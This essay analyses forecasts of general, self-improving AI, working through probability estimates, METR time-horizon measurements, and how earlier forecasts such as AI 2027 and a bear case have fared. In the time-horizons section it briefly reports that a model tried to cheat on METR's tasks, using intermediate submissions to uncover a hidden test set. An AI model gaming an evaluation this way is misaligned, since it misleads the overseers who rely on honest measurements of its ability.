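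The same numbers give the probability of failure at each step. There is a 10 per cent chance that grading isn't enough, a 45 per cent chance that models master gradeable tasks without becoming general, and a 22.5 per cent chance that they become general without runaway improvement. The overall probability of success also depends heavily on the inputs, rising to 44 per cent if each 0.5 is replaced with 0.7.

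### Linked premises and other routes

Each probability in the formula is the chance that a condition holds given that the earlier ones do. A forecaster who estimates each condition separately and multiplies the results is assuming that the conditions are independent, which they probably aren't. For example, a model that generalises well from its training is more likely both to handle unfamiliar tasks and to judge well which experiments are worth running.

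Suppose models are equally likely to turn out to generalise well or badly. The second and third conditions each have an 80 per cent chance if models generalise well and a 20 per cent chance if they generalise badly. The chance of both is then half of 0.8² plus half of 0.2², or 34 per cent. Each condition on its own has a 50 per cent chance, so multiplying the two as if they were independent would give only 25 per cent. Including the 0.9 for the first condition, the whole estimate is 31 per cent rather than 22.

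A link between conditions can also lower the estimate. If laboratories use up the easiest improvements on the way to general intelligence, later ones will be harder to find, which makes the third condition less likely once the second holds.

The 22 per cent is the chance of reaching general, self-accelerating AI by this route alone, and the other common error is to read it as the total chance. Automated AI research could come first and supply the missing general ability. Models could learn on the job, which would remove Patel's dilemma about training skills in advance. Or someone could invent a different kind of system. If these other routes together have a 20 per cent chance of success when the main argument fails, the total is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2, or 38 per cent.

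### Three outcomes and their early signs

The premises separate three outcomes that would look much alike to anyone who watched only the best-known benchmarks.

In the first scenario, a self-improvement loop becomes general. Skills carry over to unfamiliar and ungraded work, and each better model speeds up AI research. This requires both the third and fourth premises to be true.

In the second scenario, models improve rapidly only at work that can be graded, such as mathematics, programming and some parts of AI research. They remain poor at choosing a research direction or running a company. Research may become several times faster before the work that AI can't do limits further gains.

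In the third, models can learn the remaining skills, but only through practice in the real world, as Reed argues. General ability then arrives one field at a time, as fast as businesses adopt AI and find out whether its decisions were good.

| What to watch | General loop | Confined surge | Paced by deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills that nobody trained | Improve about as fast as trained ones | Hardly improve | Improve once models start working in that field |
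| Gap between test scores and expert judgement of real work | Narrows everywhere | Widens | Narrows first where companies use AI most |
| Time to halve the computing needed for a fixed standard, with research resources constant | Keeps getting shorter | Gets shorter, then levels off | Changes little |
| What laboratories buy | Fewer tasks for particular fields | More tasks in gradeable fields | Records from working businesses |

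One outcome could turn into another, so a forecaster has to keep checking the signs. For example, a confined surge that included much of AI research might produce a method for learning on the job, which would make the surge general.

The answers so far are mixed. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. This is consistent with a surge confined to easily checked tasks. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of data on it from before reasoning models arrived, so it could easily have missed a change.

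OpenAI's figures on its own research are uneven in a different way. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. A computer can test whether inference code works and how fast it runs, so difficulty with grading probably doesn't fully explain the failures.

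### What METR's time horizons measure

Many forecasts rely on the time horizon, a measure METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. A model with a two-hour horizon may spend only minutes on a task that takes people two hours, or fail at once.

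METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. Researchers first estimate how long an expert takes on each task, then fit a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success. In a simple form, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 7 hours and 20 per cent of the time on tasks of 108 hours.

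In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour. At the new rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at METR's original estimate of a seven-month doubling time.

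The trend is steep enough that it would hold even with considerable measurement error, but individual figures are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test suite then contained few very long tasks, and the best models were already solving most of the suite. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' results by up to 20 per cent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat. The model had, for example, used its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests.

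Cotra's forecast illustrates the risk of revising a prediction because of a single result. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she thought that was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

### Why the trend can't settle the question

Even perfect measurements of this kind would not distinguish between the three outcomes, because AI would improve rapidly at software tasks in all three. Programming has good automatic graders, and companies already use AI for it more than for almost anything else.

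Suppose a forecaster starts with the three outcomes equally likely. She thinks the chance of seeing such growth in time horizons is 90 per cent under a general loop, 90 per cent under a confined surge and 70 per cent if deployment sets the pace. After seeing the growth, she should revise their probabilities to 36, 36 and 28 per cent, which means she has learned almost nothing about which one is happening.

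Suppose that models also began to improve just as fast at work that only experts can judge, and that the chances of this under the three outcomes were 60, 10 and 30 per cent. If she again started with equal probabilities for the outcomes, her new probabilities would also be 60, 10 and 30 per cent. A modest result on the right kind of task can therefore change her forecast more than an impressive one on software.

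METR has begun to collect such results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But models have improved at designing evaluations, a task with no automatic grade. A year earlier they were "clearly below" the bar, while newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

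Horizons are also much shorter on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. In one extrapolation, the best models have a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. That is 133 times their horizon on work at OpenAI, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's measured 27 hours is for 50 per cent success, which on the simple curve above corresponds to only about 7 hours at 80 per cent. The remaining gap is more than thirtyfold. Naam acknowledges the objections that some of the tasks employees gave the agents may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies.

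The OpenAI data also suggest that length isn't the main difficulty. Success falls slowly, from 80 per cent on 12-minute tasks to about 50 per cent on tasks 10 to 20 times as long. On the simple curve, it would fall that far on tasks only four times as long. Many of the failures must therefore happen on short tasks, perhaps because the agent lacks a skill or some information about the project. A longer horizon on self-contained tasks wouldn't necessarily fix that.

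It isn't clear how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite horizon would be the right threshold, and they now prefer to extrapolate how much faster AI makes programmers.

### Better training environments and the trend

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a post from the second half of 2025, predicts that better training environments will be an important source of progress but will not push it above trend. It argues against a popular view that laboratories had been training on poor environments and that progress would jump once they had good ones.

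The argument is that a steady trend is already the sum of many advances, each of which feels enormous to the people working on it. Laboratories had been improving their environments throughout 2025, so the trend already included those improvements. Moving more effort into environments would take it away from other work that was nearly as useful.

This forecast depends on the second premise, especially on whether AI can create its own training tasks. Redwood Research accepts that progress could accelerate if models build environments for their successors. But it expects the effect to grow gradually, because models would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build good ones alone. It guesses that building good ones alone would require 80 per cent reliability on tasks of about 24 hours, which is perhaps three years away.

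*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times for METR's horizons of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The November 2026 figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, so by this measure progress is nearly twice as fast as the historical trend and about a fifth faster than in 2025. Redwood Research's extrapolation put month-long tasks about three years away, in 2028. At the current rate, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours by about September 2027.

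So progress has been faster than the steady pace in the post's default forecast. The narrower claim about environments is still open, because nobody has published an estimate of how much of the extra speed came from them. Another forecast from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that the fast trend would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing. That slowdown had not appeared by November.

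### Whether skills would leave the checkable fields

Ruthenis predicted in *A Bear Case* (March 5, 2025) that current methods would not lead to general intelligence. Reinforcement learning would make language models reliable tools for some fixed tasks, but it would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". The forecast depends on the third premise.

Ruthenis pictures a model's competence as separate points, each with a small neighbourhood, rather than a connected region. A model may do one task brilliantly and fail at a very similar one, even if anyone who could do the first could do the second. The weak transfer between training environments fits this picture well, but the experiments on combining skills fit it much less well.

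The prediction has done worst in mathematics. Ruthenis expected that longer reasoning would not "solve" mathematics, and added that if it did, the consequences might invalidate the other predictions. AI hasn't solved mathematics, but it has since proved famous open problems, which brings it much closer than Ruthenis expected. *A Bear Case* also says that software agents break down once a project becomes complex. Models that complete half of a set of 27-hour tasks have gone well beyond that, though they still fail at many shorter jobs inside a laboratory.

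The central claim has held up better. Training on mathematics did improve one small model's conversation, but the benefit soon levelled off, and models are still clearly weak on METR's tests of judgement. As of December 2026, the strong forecast that skills will hardly transfer beyond checkable fields looks wrong, but it remains plausible that they will transfer and still fall well short of what people can do. The improvement in designing evaluations is evidence against this weaker forecast, and a few more results like it would be strong evidence.

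Ruthenis also expected someone to find a different approach to AI, probably in the 2030s, after which progress would be very fast. A reader could therefore accept the whole bear case about current methods and still assign a substantial probability to general AI arriving by another route.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 3, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading laboratory, which speeds up AI research. The laboratory goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario depends on the fourth premise and on skill at AI research bringing general ability with it.

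*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that figure to about 75 per cent in July. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing and staff would move those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

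Then the evidence on research speed changed sharply. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data that outsiders rarely see. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop it.

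In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 per cent. Unless companies deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

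They reached the 2027 date by several methods, most of which give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's account of its own automation. If those are wrong, many of the dates will shift together.

The estimate deserves some weight, because METR is independent and had unusual access. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The public part relies largely on an index of benchmark scores, which again favours gradeable work. A pace that has doubled could also stay at its new level. Lifland and colleagues use a speed-up of 1.2 times in May and 1.7 times in November, but two points are too few to show that each gain makes the next one faster.

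As of December 2026, events are ahead of the scenario's schedule on the speed of AI research at one company and behind it on many of the other measurable predictions. Naam finds the scenario especially far off on real work, where it predicted task lengths more than 100 times those inside OpenAI and Google. The date for its most important prediction, that automated coding leads quickly to general superintelligence, hasn't arrived yet. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company still decide what to study and which results to pursue. For the scenario to come true, AI would also have to take over those decisions, which are the part of research that nobody has a good grader for.
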